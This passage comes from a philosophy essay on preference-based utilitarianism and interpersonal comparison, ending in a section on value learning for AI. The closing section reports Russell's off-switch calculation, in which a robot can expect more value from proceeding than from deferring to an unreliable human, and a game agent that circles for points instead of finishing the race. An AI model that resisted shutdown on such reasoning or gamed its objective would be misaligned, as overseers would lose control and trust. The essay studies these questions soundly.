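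This restricts which preferences she can use. Broome says that he prefers getting up early on Saturdays to wasting time in bed, although he sometimes stays in bed. By "prefers" he means that he thinks getting up would be better for him. If preferences are judgements of this kind, preferencism has the same problem as Harsanyi's account of the addict, whose judgement seemed to have nothing to be right or wrong about. Broome therefore says that a preferencist must understand preferences as dispositions to choose. But Jack, the smoker, is disposed to smoke, and Harsanyi sided with Jack's considered judgement that he should quit. If that judgement is about what would be better for Jack, it is the kind of preference that Broome says a preferencist can't use.

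Most preferencists would answer that Jack would choose differently in ideal conditions. Like Railton, Broome has the ideal person choose on behalf of herself as she actually is. (This also removes altruistic preferences, since the person is choosing only for herself.)

In ideal conditions a person will presumably think before she chooses, but on the preferencist view she mustn't think about which outcome would be better for her. She has to picture the alternatives as accurately as she can and then simply come to prefer one. Broome calls this "not the most plausible model of thinking" and credits Griffin with developing the objection. A preferencist therefore can't demand reasons in the most natural way, by asking a person what would be good about the thing she wants.

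The preferencist can try to avoid the circle by distinguishing a person's own good from other kinds of value. The teacher's belief that the organ is worth restoring isn't about her own good, so it creates no circle. But the preferencist still has to say whether the belief is true. If it is, the organ has a value that doesn't come from preferences, so preferences don't determine everything that is good. If it is false, the teacher might lose her preference if she were better informed. Someone who claims only that preferences determine a person's own good can accept that the belief is true, but a preferencist in Broome's sense can't. She may therefore have to discount many of the preferences people care about most, because those preferences rest on similar beliefs.

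Utilitarians also need to know *how much* better one outcome is than another. Broome thinks a preferencist can work this out for one person from the risks she would take. If she prefers A to B and B to C, and is indifferent between B and an even chance of A or C, then she prefers A to B exactly as much as she prefers B to C.

To compare well-being between people, Harsanyi relied on extended preferences, which are preferences between being one person, with that person's attitudes and situation, and being another. Broome would rather be a philosopher with a philosopher's values than an economist with an economist's, and he imagines that many economists would prefer the opposite. If there is no true answer about which life is better, fully informed people can go on disagreeing, and a preferencist has no basis for choosing between them. If there is a true answer and fully informed people would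 agree on it, they would agree *because* it was true, so the goodness of the lives would determine their preferences.

Broome concludes that preference-based utilitarianism fails because comparing what is good for different people requires a theory of good that doesn't come from preferences. He doesn't rule out that preferences determine what is good for a single person. An observer could accept Harsanyi's view of each person's good, give up adding these goods together, and compare people's claims by Scanlon's standard of urgency.

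### Whose list and whose reasons

That observer would need a list of urgent things, and where he grew up might strongly influence what he puts on it. Putting food before monuments seems obvious to someone who thinks of the monument as a private project. But the builder may think that he owes it to his god, and that a man who feeds himself first has his priorities badly wrong. Harsanyi's list of basic desires, which expands Parfit's and which he believes nearly everyone shares, includes the desire to act consistently with one's basic moral values. If the monument is a duty, building it falls under that desire. Much then depends on whether the observer calls it a duty or a project, and his own religion would very likely influence that judgment.

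Defenders of objective standards can answer that people everywhere want to avoid hunger, pain and early death, even if some are willing to endure them for a cause. The worry about culture is weaker for these items than for others that people often add, such as schooling. De Vita discusses a boy in northeastern Brazil who can't attend school because he has to work. He and his parents may well rank more income above more school. De Vita thinks a policy-maker should ask what would have to change in the boy's circumstances for education to become important to the family. This is better than telling them that they are wrong, and it might lead to a grant for families whose children attend school. But the policy-maker has already decided that the family ought to value education. De Vita supports his approach with evidence that people's attitudes to goods and rights depend on what the authorities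 have already provided. Policy-makers' attitudes to education presumably depend on this too, since most of them went to school.

Harsanyi complains that Scanlon's theory doesn't tell us how to decide which of two people has the more valuable assortment of substantive goods, or how much the people's own attitudes should affect the answer. An observer doesn't need this guidance when one person is starving and the other wants a monument. But if one has a warm house and no friends, and the other has friends and a cold house, the observer needs some way to rank the goods, and different cultures may well rank them differently.

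Demanding reasons has a different drawback: some people are much better at giving them than others. A retired barrister who wanted organ pipes could speak to the trustees about heritage, music education and village life. A retired farm worker might want them just as much, and for the same reasons, but only manage to say that the place isn't right without them. If the trustees reward good speeches, they will favour those with the most practice at making them, who are probably less likely to live in cold houses.

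Strictly speaking, the demand is that people *have* reasons, whether or not they can state them. People pick up many preferences from experience without noticing, as Harsanyi's account of unreasoned preferences suggests, and the experience may have taught them something. So the trustees could look for the farm worker's reasons themselves, by visiting the church or talking to people who know him. They would have to avoid crediting him with reasons that appeal to them but aren't his. But if they only listen to what he says at the meeting, they may conclude that he has no reasons when he has very good ones.

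A list of urgent needs can help people who are bad at explaining themselves. Nobody has to explain why he wants to be warm, so the trustees can order heating oil for a man who hardly speaks. But the organ isn't on the list, so he still has to explain that request himself or hope that one of the trustees will explain it for him.

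## Comparing preferences between people

Trustees who distrusted every list of urgent needs could try to help whoever wanted help most, judging by preferences alone. They would have to compare the farm worker's wish for an organ with somebody else's wish for a warm house. Each applicant can say what he would give up to get something else, but that only ranks his own options. Officials and designers of systems with many users face the same difficulty.

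### Two people and two options

Suppose an observer must choose between X and Y, and the choice affects only Ann and Ben. Ann prefers X and Ben prefers Y. Neither cares what the other gets, so neither person's gain is counted twice. The observer assigns each person a number for each option, then adds up the numbers for each option.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.8 |
| Sum | 1 | 0.8 |

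The sum favours X. But the observer could equally well have written 0 and 1.6 for Ben, since doubling every number on his scale doesn't change the preferences they represent. The sums would then be 1 for X and 1.6 for Y, which favours Y.

Adding the same number to everything on Ben's scale causes a different problem. If the observer adds 10 to Ben's original numbers, the sums are 11 and 10.8, so X still has the higher total, but Ben now looks better off than Ann whatever happens. An observer who wanted to help the worse-off person first would then attend only to Ann. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, distinguish two kinds of comparison. A *level* comparison is about whether one person is better off than another. Adding up benefits requires *unit* comparisons, which are about whether one person gains more than another loses,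 as when someone gives $5 towards a mosquito net because the child who sleeps under it will gain far more than the donor loses.

Greaves and Lederman think some comparisons of both kinds are plainly true, and that a theory of well-being that can't account for them is false. Hedonists can try to compare people's brain states, and list theorists can compare their circumstances. But a preference theorist has one ranking for Ann and another for Ben, with no obvious connection between them.

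He might avoid the problem by approving only changes that everyone prefers or at least doesn't mind, but then he can't choose between X and Y. Some economists have gone further and approved any change in which the winners could afford to compensate the losers. Greaves and Lederman object that this implicitly compares people's well-being, because it assumes that an extra dollar makes the same difference to everyone, however rich they are.

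### Measuring with gambles

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method at least measures how far apart one person's options are. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use fruit as an example. Suppose Ben likes bananas best and coconuts least, and the observer assigns bananas 1 and coconuts 0. If Ben is indifferent between a strawberry and an even chance of a banana or a coconut, the strawberry gets 0.5. If he would swap the strawberry for a 10 per cent chance of a banana and a 90 per cent chance of a coconut, it gets at most 0.1.

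For this to work, Ben's preferences between gambles have to satisfy four axioms. He must be able to compare any two gambles, and his ranking must be transitive. If he prefers one gamble to another, mixing the same chance of a third gamble into both must not reverse his preference. And if he prefers A to B and B to C, he must prefer B to some mixture of A and C, and prefer some other mixture of A and C to B. The utility of any gamble is then its expected utility, the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

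The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Any scale U′ = aU + b, where a is positive, represents Ben's preferences equally well. In the original example, the 0.8 for Y might mean that Ben is indifferent between Y and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of a better outcome Z and a 20 per cent chance of X. If the observer doubles the scale, Z is worth 2, and the gamble is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, the same as Y. So Ben's attitudes to risk determine the proportions of his scale but not its size, and the observer's choice between X and Y depended on its size.

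### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

In 1955 Harsanyi published a theorem which seems to show that an observer ought to add utilities up. It rests on the three premises that Broome criticised, applied here to gambles whose probabilities everyone agrees on:

1. Each person's preferences between gambles satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.
2. The observer's own ranking of the same gambles, as better or worse overall, satisfies them too.
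3. If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, they are equally good. If somebody prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the first is better.

Given these assumptions, the observer's ranking must follow a formula of the form

W = Σ wᵢuᵢ + c,

where uᵢ is person i's utility, wᵢ is a positive weight for that person, and c is a constant. The constant depends only on where the observer puts his zero, and it never affects which option comes out ahead.

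It may seem surprising that assumptions about gambles should lead to addition. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show how with an observer who might give Ann an apple and Ben a strawberry. Let the outcome in which both get coconuts, which they like least, be worth 0. In one gamble, a coin decides whether both get their fruit or both get coconuts. In another, the coin decides which of them gets fruit, and the other gets a coconut. Each person has an even chance of fruit in both gambles and so is indifferent between them. By the third assumption, the gambles are equally good:

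½ W(both get fruit) + ½ × 0 = ½ W(only Ann does) + ½ W(only Ben does).

The value of giving both their fruit is therefore the value of giving it to Ann alone plus the value of giving it to Ben alone. When only what Ann gets varies, the observer has to follow her preferences, so the value of her getting fruit is her utility multiplied by some fixed weight. The same goes for Ben.

Egalitarians may object to the first step. Ann and Ben always end up alike with the first gamble and never do with the second, so an egalitarian may think the first is better even though Ann and Ben are both indifferent. Peter Diamond objected to the second assumption in 1967. Suppose Ann and Ben both need the only dose of a medicine, and giving it to either would be equally good. The axioms imply that tossing a coin for it is no better than handing it to Ann, but many people think the toss is better because it gives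 Ben a chance.

Even if we accept all three assumptions, they barely restrict the weights. The weights must be positive, so the observer can't ignore anyone or count anyone's preferences against them. Equal weights satisfy the assumptions, but so do weights that count Ben's utility twice or a thousand times as much as Ann's. On the original scales, X ranks above Y if Ben's weight is less than 1.25 times Ann's, and below Y if it is more. A weight also has meaning only relative to a scale. If the observer doubles Ben's numbers and halves his weight, every result stays the same.

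Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that an observer can always build the weights into the scales, so that the formula becomes a plain sum. But this only helps an observer who has already decided how to rank the options, because he needs that ranking to choose scales on which it comes out as a sum. It doesn't help an observer who is still trying to find out whether X is better than Y.

### The impartial observer

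Harsanyi's other argument, from 1953, might seem to supply equal weights. He held that moral judgements are impartial, and that someone judges impartially if he ranks societies without knowing which person he will be in them. Such an observer should assume he has an equal chance of being each person. If he follows von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, he will rank societies by the average of people's utilities. For Ann and Ben, the average is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 under X and ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.4 under Y.

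The economist William Vickrey had suggested something similar in 1945. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, compares his version with Harsanyi's. Vickrey's observer knows what incomes people have but not which will be his, and he judges them all by his own tastes. Harsanyi's observer has to imagine having each person's tastes as well as that person's income and position. Vickrey's version leads to a single utilitarian formula only if everyone has the same attitude to risk. Mongin also doubts that an observer who keeps his own tastes is impartial enough.

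Mongin questions both steps that lead to equal chances. Being impartial needn't mean pretending not to know who one is, and not knowing needn't mean treating every possibility as equally likely. Rawls refused to use probabilities here at all, and thought that people who didn't know their place in society would choose the society whose worst position is best.

Even if the chances are equal, doubling Ben's scale raises the average for Y from 0.4 to 0.8, and Y wins, just as before. Equal chances guarantee that each person counts once, but they don't determine how much a unit on Ben's scale is worth in units of Ann's. To determine that, the observer must be able to compare being Ann in X with being Ben in Y.

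### Utility and well-being

Sen and the economist John Weymark had a different objection, which would apply even if everyone's scales were comparable. Harsanyi may have shown that an observer should add up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, but he hasn't shown that these measure well-being, and his argument supports utilitarianism only if they do.

Suppose well-being can be measured on a scale other than von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, and three outcomes give Ann 0, 25 and 100 units on it. She is cautious, and is indifferent between 25 units for certain and an even chance of 0 or 100. Her utility for the middle outcome must then lie halfway between the other two, so her utilities could be 0, 5 and 10, the square roots of her units of well-being. Suppose the square-root rule holds at every level of well-being, and that it also holds for Ben, whose utility has the same weight as Ann's. If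 Ann gets 100 units and Ben none, their utilities add up to 10. If they get 36 units each, their utilities add up to 12. Harsanyi's formula therefore ranks the equal split higher, while a utilitarian who adds up well-being would favour the unequal one, because its total is 100 rather than 72.

Harsanyi never accepted that there was a problem. He replied that if Sen agreed to choose policies by adding up these utilities, then refusing to call them welfare was a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Sen thought he could judge differences in people's welfare by introspection, without using gambles.

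Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi by arguing that Sen's question has no definite content. Suppose someone moving cube-shaped packages asks whether a package twice as big needs a door twice as wide. It does if "twice as big" means twice the side length, but not if it means twice the volume, and the ordinary use of "big" doesn't settle which is meant. Greaves thinks "well-being" was similarly vague before the 1940s. People could say which of two lives was better for someone, but "twice as much better" had no fixed meaning. Harsanyi gave it one and showed that, with this meaning, the (weighted) utilitarian formula follows from his assumptions.

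Critics who want a different scale need to propose one. Greaves considers counting the smallest steps between one level of happiness and the next, or finding some physical quantity in the brain that happiness depends on. Both require hedonism, and nobody knows whether the brain works in a way that makes either possible. One could also add up separate scores for health, housing, education and so on, but this works only if the value of each doesn't depend on the others, which seems unlikely.

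Harsanyi also has a reason to prefer his own scale. Suppose Ann would rather have 30 units on the other scale for certain than an even chance of 0 or 100. Someone who maximises total well-being on that scale has to choose the gamble for her, since it is worth 50 units on average, even when the choice affects nobody else. An observer who wants to respect her preferences can't do that. A hedonist with a definite scale of pleasure could, and would say that Ann is too cautious. So the dispute is partly about words, as Greaves says, but also about whether people's attitudes to risk should have this much authority.

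Greaves limits her defence to the scale for a single person. She agrees with the critics that Harsanyi has established at most a *weighted* utilitarianism, and sets the weights aside.

### Being Ann and being Ben

Harsanyi hoped to get the weights from extended preferences. According to Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, the observer first imagines being in Ann's position if X happens, with Ann's income, health, job and family, and also with Ann's tastes and the upbringing and values behind them. Then she does the same for Ben if Y happens, and asks which of the two she would rather be. She is not supposed to judge Ben's life, which she might hate, by her own tastes.

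If she can do this for every person and outcome, and for gambles between them, she has a single ranking that covers both people. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method then gives her a common scale, on which 0 might stand for the worst life she considers and 1 for the best. But another observer may get different numbers:

| | Ann in X | Ann in Y | Ben in X | Ben in Y | Sum for X | Sum for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
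| First observer | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Second observer | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

Both observers agree with Ann that X is better for her, and with Ben that Y is better for him. But the first thinks Ann has more at stake, and the second thinks Ben does. Unless the observers have some reason to agree, each observer's own preferences determine the comparison.

Harsanyi thought observers would agree if they described the alternatives fully enough. Suppose one person would rather have an adventurous life and a taste for adventure, and another would rather have a quiet life and a taste for quiet. Something in their genes or upbringing must have caused this difference. Harsanyi proposed adding those causes to the description of each life. By the laws of psychology, anyone subject to the same causes will have the same preferences, so he expected the disagreement to disappear.

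### Causes and objects

Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, argues that this is a mistake. In one of his examples, a person's preferences between comfort (c) and excitement (e) depend on her age, t. At any age, they follow the formula

U = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e.

As she gets older, she cares more about comfort. Suppose log c is 2 and log e is 1. Then U is 1.2 when she is 20 and 1.5 when she is 50. It would be wrong to conclude that she is better off at 50, or that she would like to be 50. Dividing the formula by t/100 gives another one that represents exactly the same preferences at each age:

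V = log c + (100/t − 1) log e.

V is 6 at age 20 and 3 at age 50, so it falls while U rises. Age is a cause of her preferences here. The formulas show what she prefers at each age, but not how she ranks the ages themselves.

Harsanyi's psychological laws are like these formulas. We might use them to work out what anyone would prefer, given certain genes and upbringing, but each set of causes produces a different ranking, and the laws don't combine these rankings into one that everyone shares. Broome prefers an academic's life to a financial adviser's because an academic has a slight chance of adding to knowledge. He wouldn't care about this if he had the adviser's values, but he does care now, and thinking about the causes of his values doesn't free him from their influence.

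Broome finds a second argument mixed in with the first. If you took on everything about Ann, there would be nothing left of you, so her life would be exactly as good for you as it is for her. It must then be equally good for every observer. And if preferring a life is what makes it better for someone, all observers must have the same extended preferences.

Broome accepts the first part but rejects the last step. He argues that whether Ann in X is better off than Ben in Y can hardly depend on which of them a third person would rather be. A preference theorist can't reply that well-informed observers will prefer whichever life is better, because the comparison would then rest on which life is better, not on what the observers prefer. Broome makes the same point in his case against preferencism.

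### Sympathy in place of empathy

Adler thinks Harsanyi's argument goes wrong even earlier, when Harsanyi asks the observer to imagine being somebody else. In Adler's example, the observer, Sue Dean, was born in 1980 and has to compare Cleopatra's life with Shakespeare's. But she couldn't have been born in the first century BC, so Harsanyi is asking for her preference between two impossible situations.

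Adler considers several repairs. Sue could leave out whatever she couldn't possibly have, but that would exclude having written *Hamlet*, which was surely part of what made Shakespeare's life good. She could imagine only the experiences, but somebody who wrote rubbish and believed it was *Hamlet* would have had those too. Or she could pretend to be Shakespeare, as an actor does, but people want different things from fiction than from their own lives. She might enjoy a story about an addict killed at 50 just after resolving to reform more than one about a contented accountant, without thinking the addict better off.

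Greaves and Lederman are less worried about this. A woman who knows that her illness is incurable can still prefer to be well. Similarly, people can prefer being one person to being another while knowing who they are. The philosopher David Lewis described a madman called Heimson who believes that he himself is David Hume, though he may know that Heimson isn't Hume. If we can make sense of his belief, we can also make sense of wanting to be Hume.

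The second problem Adler raises is that an observer's preferences may reflect something other than how well off each person is. Suppose five people have incomes from $20,000 to $100,000, and an impartial observer considers being the poorest or the richest of them. She may not mind which she is, because the five incomes are the same either way, but that wouldn't mean the poorest person is as well off as the richest. An observer might also prefer, on moral grounds, being a criminal who goes to prison to being one who escapes.

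Adler therefore replaces empathy with sympathy. To compare two outcomes for Cleopatra, Sue asks which one she would want if she cared about Cleopatra and nobody else, rather than imagining being her. This avoids both problems. Sue can care about a person without being able to become her, and someone who cares about a criminal for his own sake won't want him in prison merely because he deserves it.

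But it doesn't work for comparing two people, because nobody can care *only* about Cleopatra and *only* about Shakespeare at the same time. Adler instead asks Sue to judge which of the two is better off. Greaves and Lederman object that this is to "give up the game", because the aim was to base comparisons between people on preferences, and a judgement that Shakespeare was better off isn't a preference. Adler can reply that sympathy and such judgements are closely connected, but for someone looking for the source of the weights, Greaves and Lederman are right.

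### A trilemma for extended preferences

Greaves and Lederman have their own argument against the whole approach. If preferences determine what is good for people, Ann must be better off in whichever outcome she prefers for herself. That puts a limit on what observers may prefer. Suppose Ann and Ben each prefer P to Q for themselves, but everyone would rather be Ann in Q than Ben in P, and would also rather be Ben in Q than Ann in P. If the observer respects all these preferences, he gets

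Ann in P > Ann in Q > Ben in P > Ben in Q > Ann in P,

which is a circle.

The obvious way out is to require that everyone accept Ann's ranking of her own possible lives, but it is not clear why they should. Greaves and Lederman borrow two characters from Broome: Olga, who values understanding, and Neil, who values money. Olga may think so little of a banker's preferences that she would rather be an academic who longed to be a banker than a banker who was glad to be one. She needn't be ignorant or inconsistent to want this. If the theory allows preferences like hers, it can imply that people are not always better off with what they prefer for themselves, which is the first horn of the trilemma.

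The theorist could demand more of a fully informed and rational person. On one version, every such person must rank one life at least as high as another if it is at least as good. This forces Olga to accept Neil's ranking of his own lives. But it also means that if any two such people disagree about which of two lives to have, neither life is better and they aren't equally good either. In a population the size of a country, somebody will probably think education makes a life worse. An observer then couldn't say that a life with more education was better than another person's otherwise similar life with less. The same would go for health or pleasure, so the observer could make hardly any comparisons between people.

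On the third version, fully informed people's preferences must exactly match the facts about which lives are better, so they all agree. This allows many comparisons but explains nothing, because a life is better if rational people prefer it, and people are rational only if they prefer the better life. Greaves and Lederman compare this to saying that 1 + 1 = 2 because rational people believe it, when part of being rational is believing mathematical truths.

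### Where the weights could come from

Rankings don't fix the weights, then, and neither do extended preferences, unless observers happen to agree or already know who is better off. In the one remaining proposal that relies only on preferences, Greaves and Lederman suggest that it may be a basic fact that one person wants something more than another does, as when one child wants the last scoop of ice cream more than her brother does. People often talk this way. But this fact can't be about which options Ben ranks above others or which gambles he would accept, since those are the same on both of his scales. If it is about how intensely he feels, calm people will lose out to excitable ones, and Harsanyi thought felt intensity was a poor guide to preferences anyway. Greaves and Lederman admit that hardly anyone has explored the idea.

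A theory of well-being could supply the weights. If X would spare Ann a month of severe pain and Y would give Ben a nicer view from his hotel, a hedonist or a list theorist can explain why Ann has more at stake. But the observer would then be using a standard that Ann and Ben may not share, which is what Harsanyi wanted to prevent. The observer could reduce this problem by letting each person's preferences decide what is better for that person, and using the theory only to compare the sizes of different people's gains and losses. This works as long as the theory ranks the options in the same order as the person does. But the retired teacher prefers the organ pipes, and a theory that gives great importance to comfort ranks the heating higher. If the observer measured the gap between these options by that theory, it would have the wrong sign, and he would have to overrule either her or the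 theory.

An observer can avoid such theories by giving everyone equal standing. The simplest way is to score each person's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1. This has some appeal as fair, like giving everyone one vote, and nobody can gain by having an excitable temperament. But the result can depend on which outcomes the observer includes. If only X and Y count, Ben's Y rises from 0.8 to 1, and the two options tie. They would also tie if the choice were between sparing Ann a month of pain and giving Ben his view from the hotel, which is hard to accept.

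Including every life a person could possibly lead makes the hotel view suitably trivial, but it can make serious things look trivial too. Suppose a man dreads damnation far more than anything on earth. If damnation is set at 0, all his earthly prospects fall close to 1, and the observer will count a cold house as hardly any loss to him. Greaves and Lederman mention a different rule, based on an outcome's position in each person's ranking. It has a similar fault, because the gap between two outcomes grows whenever someone thinks of another option that ranks between them.

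Finally, legislators or voters could set the weights. They might decide, for instance, that an extra £100 for a poor household counts as much as £200 for a rich one. Officials can apply such a rule openly, and citizens can change it. But the decision doesn't make the poor household's gain larger, and an observer can't use the decision to show that it was right. Those who set the weights need grounds for choosing them, presumably their own views about who gains most or something like Scanlon's standard of urgency.

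An observer needs more precise weights in some cases than in others. In the mosquito net case, any sensible weights give the same answer. When the observer compares Ann's 1 with Ben's 0.8, even a modest disagreement about the weights can change the result.

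## Preferences as the target of value learning

A trustee who isn't sure what an applicant wants can visit her, ask a colleague and change his mind. People who design a machine to help millions of strangers must decide much more in advance, including what the machine should treat as evidence of what people want and what it should do with that evidence. Value learning means inferring people's wants or values from their behaviour or judgements so that a machine can act on them. Most researchers in the field have taken preferences as its target.

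### Russell's proposal

Designers usually give a machine a fixed objective and let it find the best way to achieve it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks this is dangerous for very capable machines, because people can rarely state their objectives completely and correctly. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) proposes machines that pursue our objectives without being certain what they are. He restates the proposal as three principles in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible, it starts out uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) explains that this behaviour includes choices, requests, commands, permissions and inaction.

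Russell models this as an assistance game, in which a human and a robot both aim at what the human wants but only she knows what that is. Slides from one of his talks, posted online by the Future of Life Institute (2019), give an example. Suppose Harriet values a paperclip at 49 cents and a staple at 51, and the robot has no idea how she divides a dollar between them. She can first take two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot can then make 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. If she takes two staples, worth $1.02 to her, the robot concludes that she favours staples and makes 90, for a total of $46.92. If she takes one of each, worth $1.00, it concludes that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, for a total of $51.00. She therefore does best by choosing something she likes slightly less, because the robot also learns from her choice.

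The robot's uncertainty also gives it a reason to let her switch it off. Suppose it thinks a plan is equally likely to be worth 6 or −4 to her. If it goes ahead, it expects a value of 1. If it lets her stop the plan whenever the plan would be bad for her, it expects ½ × 6 + ½ × 0 = 3. But this assumes that she knows what she prefers and acts on it. If she stops half of the good plans and half of the bad ones, the robot expects 0.5 from deferring to her, which is less than the 1 it expects from going ahead.

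Russell wants machines to learn to predict which life each person would prefer, with a separate model for each of the billions of people on Earth if necessary. Critics often ask whose values he intends to put into the machine, and Gardels, in *Human-Compatible AI*, quotes his answer that putting in values is the mistake he wants to avoid. Russell uses the word "preferences" because he considers it free of preconceptions about morality.

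### What Russell takes from Harsanyi

Russell's first principle resembles Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy, but Harsanyi's is about what is good for a person, while Russell's is about what a machine should promote. A machine that followed Russell's principle would help the retired teacher with her organ without having to decide whether the organ was good for her.

Like Harsanyi, Russell doesn't take people's choices at face value. He treats choices between incompletely described options as indirect evidence of preferences, not as the preferences themselves. A school-leaver whose careers adviser asks her to choose between "librarian" and "coal miner" knows too little about either job to do more than guess. Russell therefore defines preferences over whole future lives, as if a person could watch a film of each before choosing. This comes close to the full-information accounts that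 Sobel and Rosati criticised. Russell says the viewer's preference depends on who she is now, which settles whose reaction counts but not whether it is a good guide to a life that would change her.

Russell also follows Harsanyi in excluding malice. He quotes the 1977 argument about goodwill, and suggests that designers may put a "(cautious) thumb on the scales of justice". He is more hesitant about envy and pride, which are very common and may be tied up with self-respect. A machine would also have trouble removing them. Let a and b be how well Alice's and Bob's own lives go. Suppose Alice cares about Bob, but also minds when he is ahead of her and enjoys it when he is behind:

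U = a + 0.5b − 0.25(b − a) = 1.25(a + 0.2b).

Another Alice, who feels no envy and cares about Bob only a little, might have the utility a + 0.2b. The two women have the same preferences, including between gambles, so the machine cannot infer from their rankings which of them is envious. Yet if it removed the envy, it would treat the first Alice as caring about Bob two and a half times as much as the second.

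Russell counts kind preferences in social utility, whereas the later Harsanyi wanted to exclude them too. Russell's robot adds up overall utilities, including what each person feels about the other. If Bob cares half as much about Alice's life as about his own, and she doesn't care about his, the total is (a) + (b + 0.5a) = 1.5a + b. The robot will then favour Alice because Bob is nicer than she is. Russell sees that this looks unfair, but replies that Bob would be at peace with the result, and asks readers to imagine that Alice is Bob's newborn daughter. The reply works for the daughter, but it is less convincing for Carl, who lost his place at the music school because nobody loved him.

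### Learning from comparisons

Companies that train chatbots use a simpler method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. The chatbot writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Engineers use many such comparisons to fit a *reward model*, a program that scores each answer. They then adjust the chatbot to produce higher-scoring answers.

The method needs an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the usual one, called Boltzmann rationality. It makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to exp(βU), where U is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If β is 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she errs less and less. With only two options, and β absorbed into the score, this becomes

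P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

If the scores are equal, the model predicts that people will choose each answer half the time. If a scores 1 more than b, it predicts that they will choose a about 73 per cent of the time. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score does not change them.

A difference in r represents how reliably people choose one answer over another, not how much better that answer is. If 99 in 100 raters prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, the gap in scores is about 4.6. If only 60 in 100 prefer the safer of two pieces of medical advice, the gap is about 0.4, even though someone's life may depend on the choice. Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured the distance between options by the risks a person would take, but this method uses how often people disagree or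 make mistakes. When many raters contribute, the scores don't show whether one person wavers or two people hold firm and opposite views.

The raters also usually answer a narrow question, such as which response follows the instructions better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the raters' answers are judgements about how good something is *of its kind*, and don't show what is good for the user as a whole. The raters usually aren't the users, either. A score can therefore predict very well what raters will pick without showing what the user prefers, how strongly she prefers it or whether she would be better off with it.

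### One request and six targets

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things that a designer might want a system to follow. Following any of them often leads to the same action, but one can invent a request for which each leads to a different action.

Suppose the teacher tells a system that manages her bank account to put whatever is left at the end of the month into the organ fund. This month £400 is left, and a gas bill for £90 is due in two days. In most months she has taken her contribution back within a week to visit her sister. She doesn't know that the organ builder is nearly bankrupt. Her house is cold. A neighbour who once lent her £400 has lost his job and is too proud to ask for it back.

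| What the system follows | What it does |
|---|---|
| Her instructions | Pays in £400, so that the gas bill goes unpaid |
| Her expressed intentions | Pays in £310 |
| Her revealed preferences | Keeps the money for visits to her sister |
| Her informed preferences | Holds the money until she can find a safer builder |
| Her well-being | Spends it on heating |
| Values | Repays the neighbour |

Few people argue that an AI should follow instructions literally. Gabriel gives the examples of King Midas and an artificial agent that was meant to score points in a boat-racing game and circled to collect them without ever finishing the race. Following a person's intentions is much better, but those intentions can be foolish or cruel. Revealed preferences can reflect addiction, malice or adaptation to circumstances. They also cover only situations people have faced, so they offer little guidance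 in an emergency.

Gabriel thinks that informed preferences avoid many mistakes but still allow people to harm themselves, since a well-informed person can have any aim. Harsanyi would dispute the word "harm". He would say that if the teacher knows everything relevant and still prefers the cold house, it is better for her. Gabriel's objection therefore assumes that her good doesn't depend on her preferences alone. A designer who shares that assumption has already chosen the fifth row of the table.

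Gabriel finds the disagreement about well-being relatively narrow, because most people accept that it includes health, security, education and relationships. But people agree much less about the relative importance of these goods, which matters here because the system has only £400. He also points out that something, such as stealing, might be in my interest without my being entitled to do it. He favours alignment with values, in the form of principles that can combine the other targets. Under one such principle, the system might follow the teacher's intentions unless doing so would wrong somebody else. It could then repay the neighbour, but only if its designers thought that an unpaid debt to a man in need was a wrong and that a machine should correct it without asking the teacher.

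### The same behaviour from opposite preferences

Five of the six targets require the system to know something about the person beyond what she says. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that the system can't learn this from her behaviour alone.

Dora can have tea or coffee, and she always takes tea. One explanation is that tea is worth 1 to her and coffee 0, and that she picks whichever is worth more. Another is that tea is worth 0 and coffee 1, and that she picks whichever is worth less. The rational Dora and the perfectly anti-rational Dora behave the same way. This remains true if she sometimes takes coffee by mistake, because the model of noisy choice predicts her behaviour from β(U(tea) − U(coffee)), and reversing the signs of both β and the utilities doesn't change that product. A third explanation is that she doesn't care about drinks and takes tea out of habit.

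More observations don't help, because each explanation can be extended to cover any further choice. Asking her doesn't help either, because answering is also something she does, and an anti-rational Dora would say that she likes tea. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann found that simplicity can't single out the sensible explanation. A description of her as minimising one scale is hardly longer than a description of her as maximising its opposite.

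We reject the anti-rational Dora because we already assume that people mostly try to get what they want, and the result shows that a machine needs some such assumption too. It must also assume something about how people fall short. Russell gives the example of a chess player who makes a losing move. A machine that assumed he was perfectly rational would conclude that he wanted to lose, so it needs to know that people can't see every consequence of a move.

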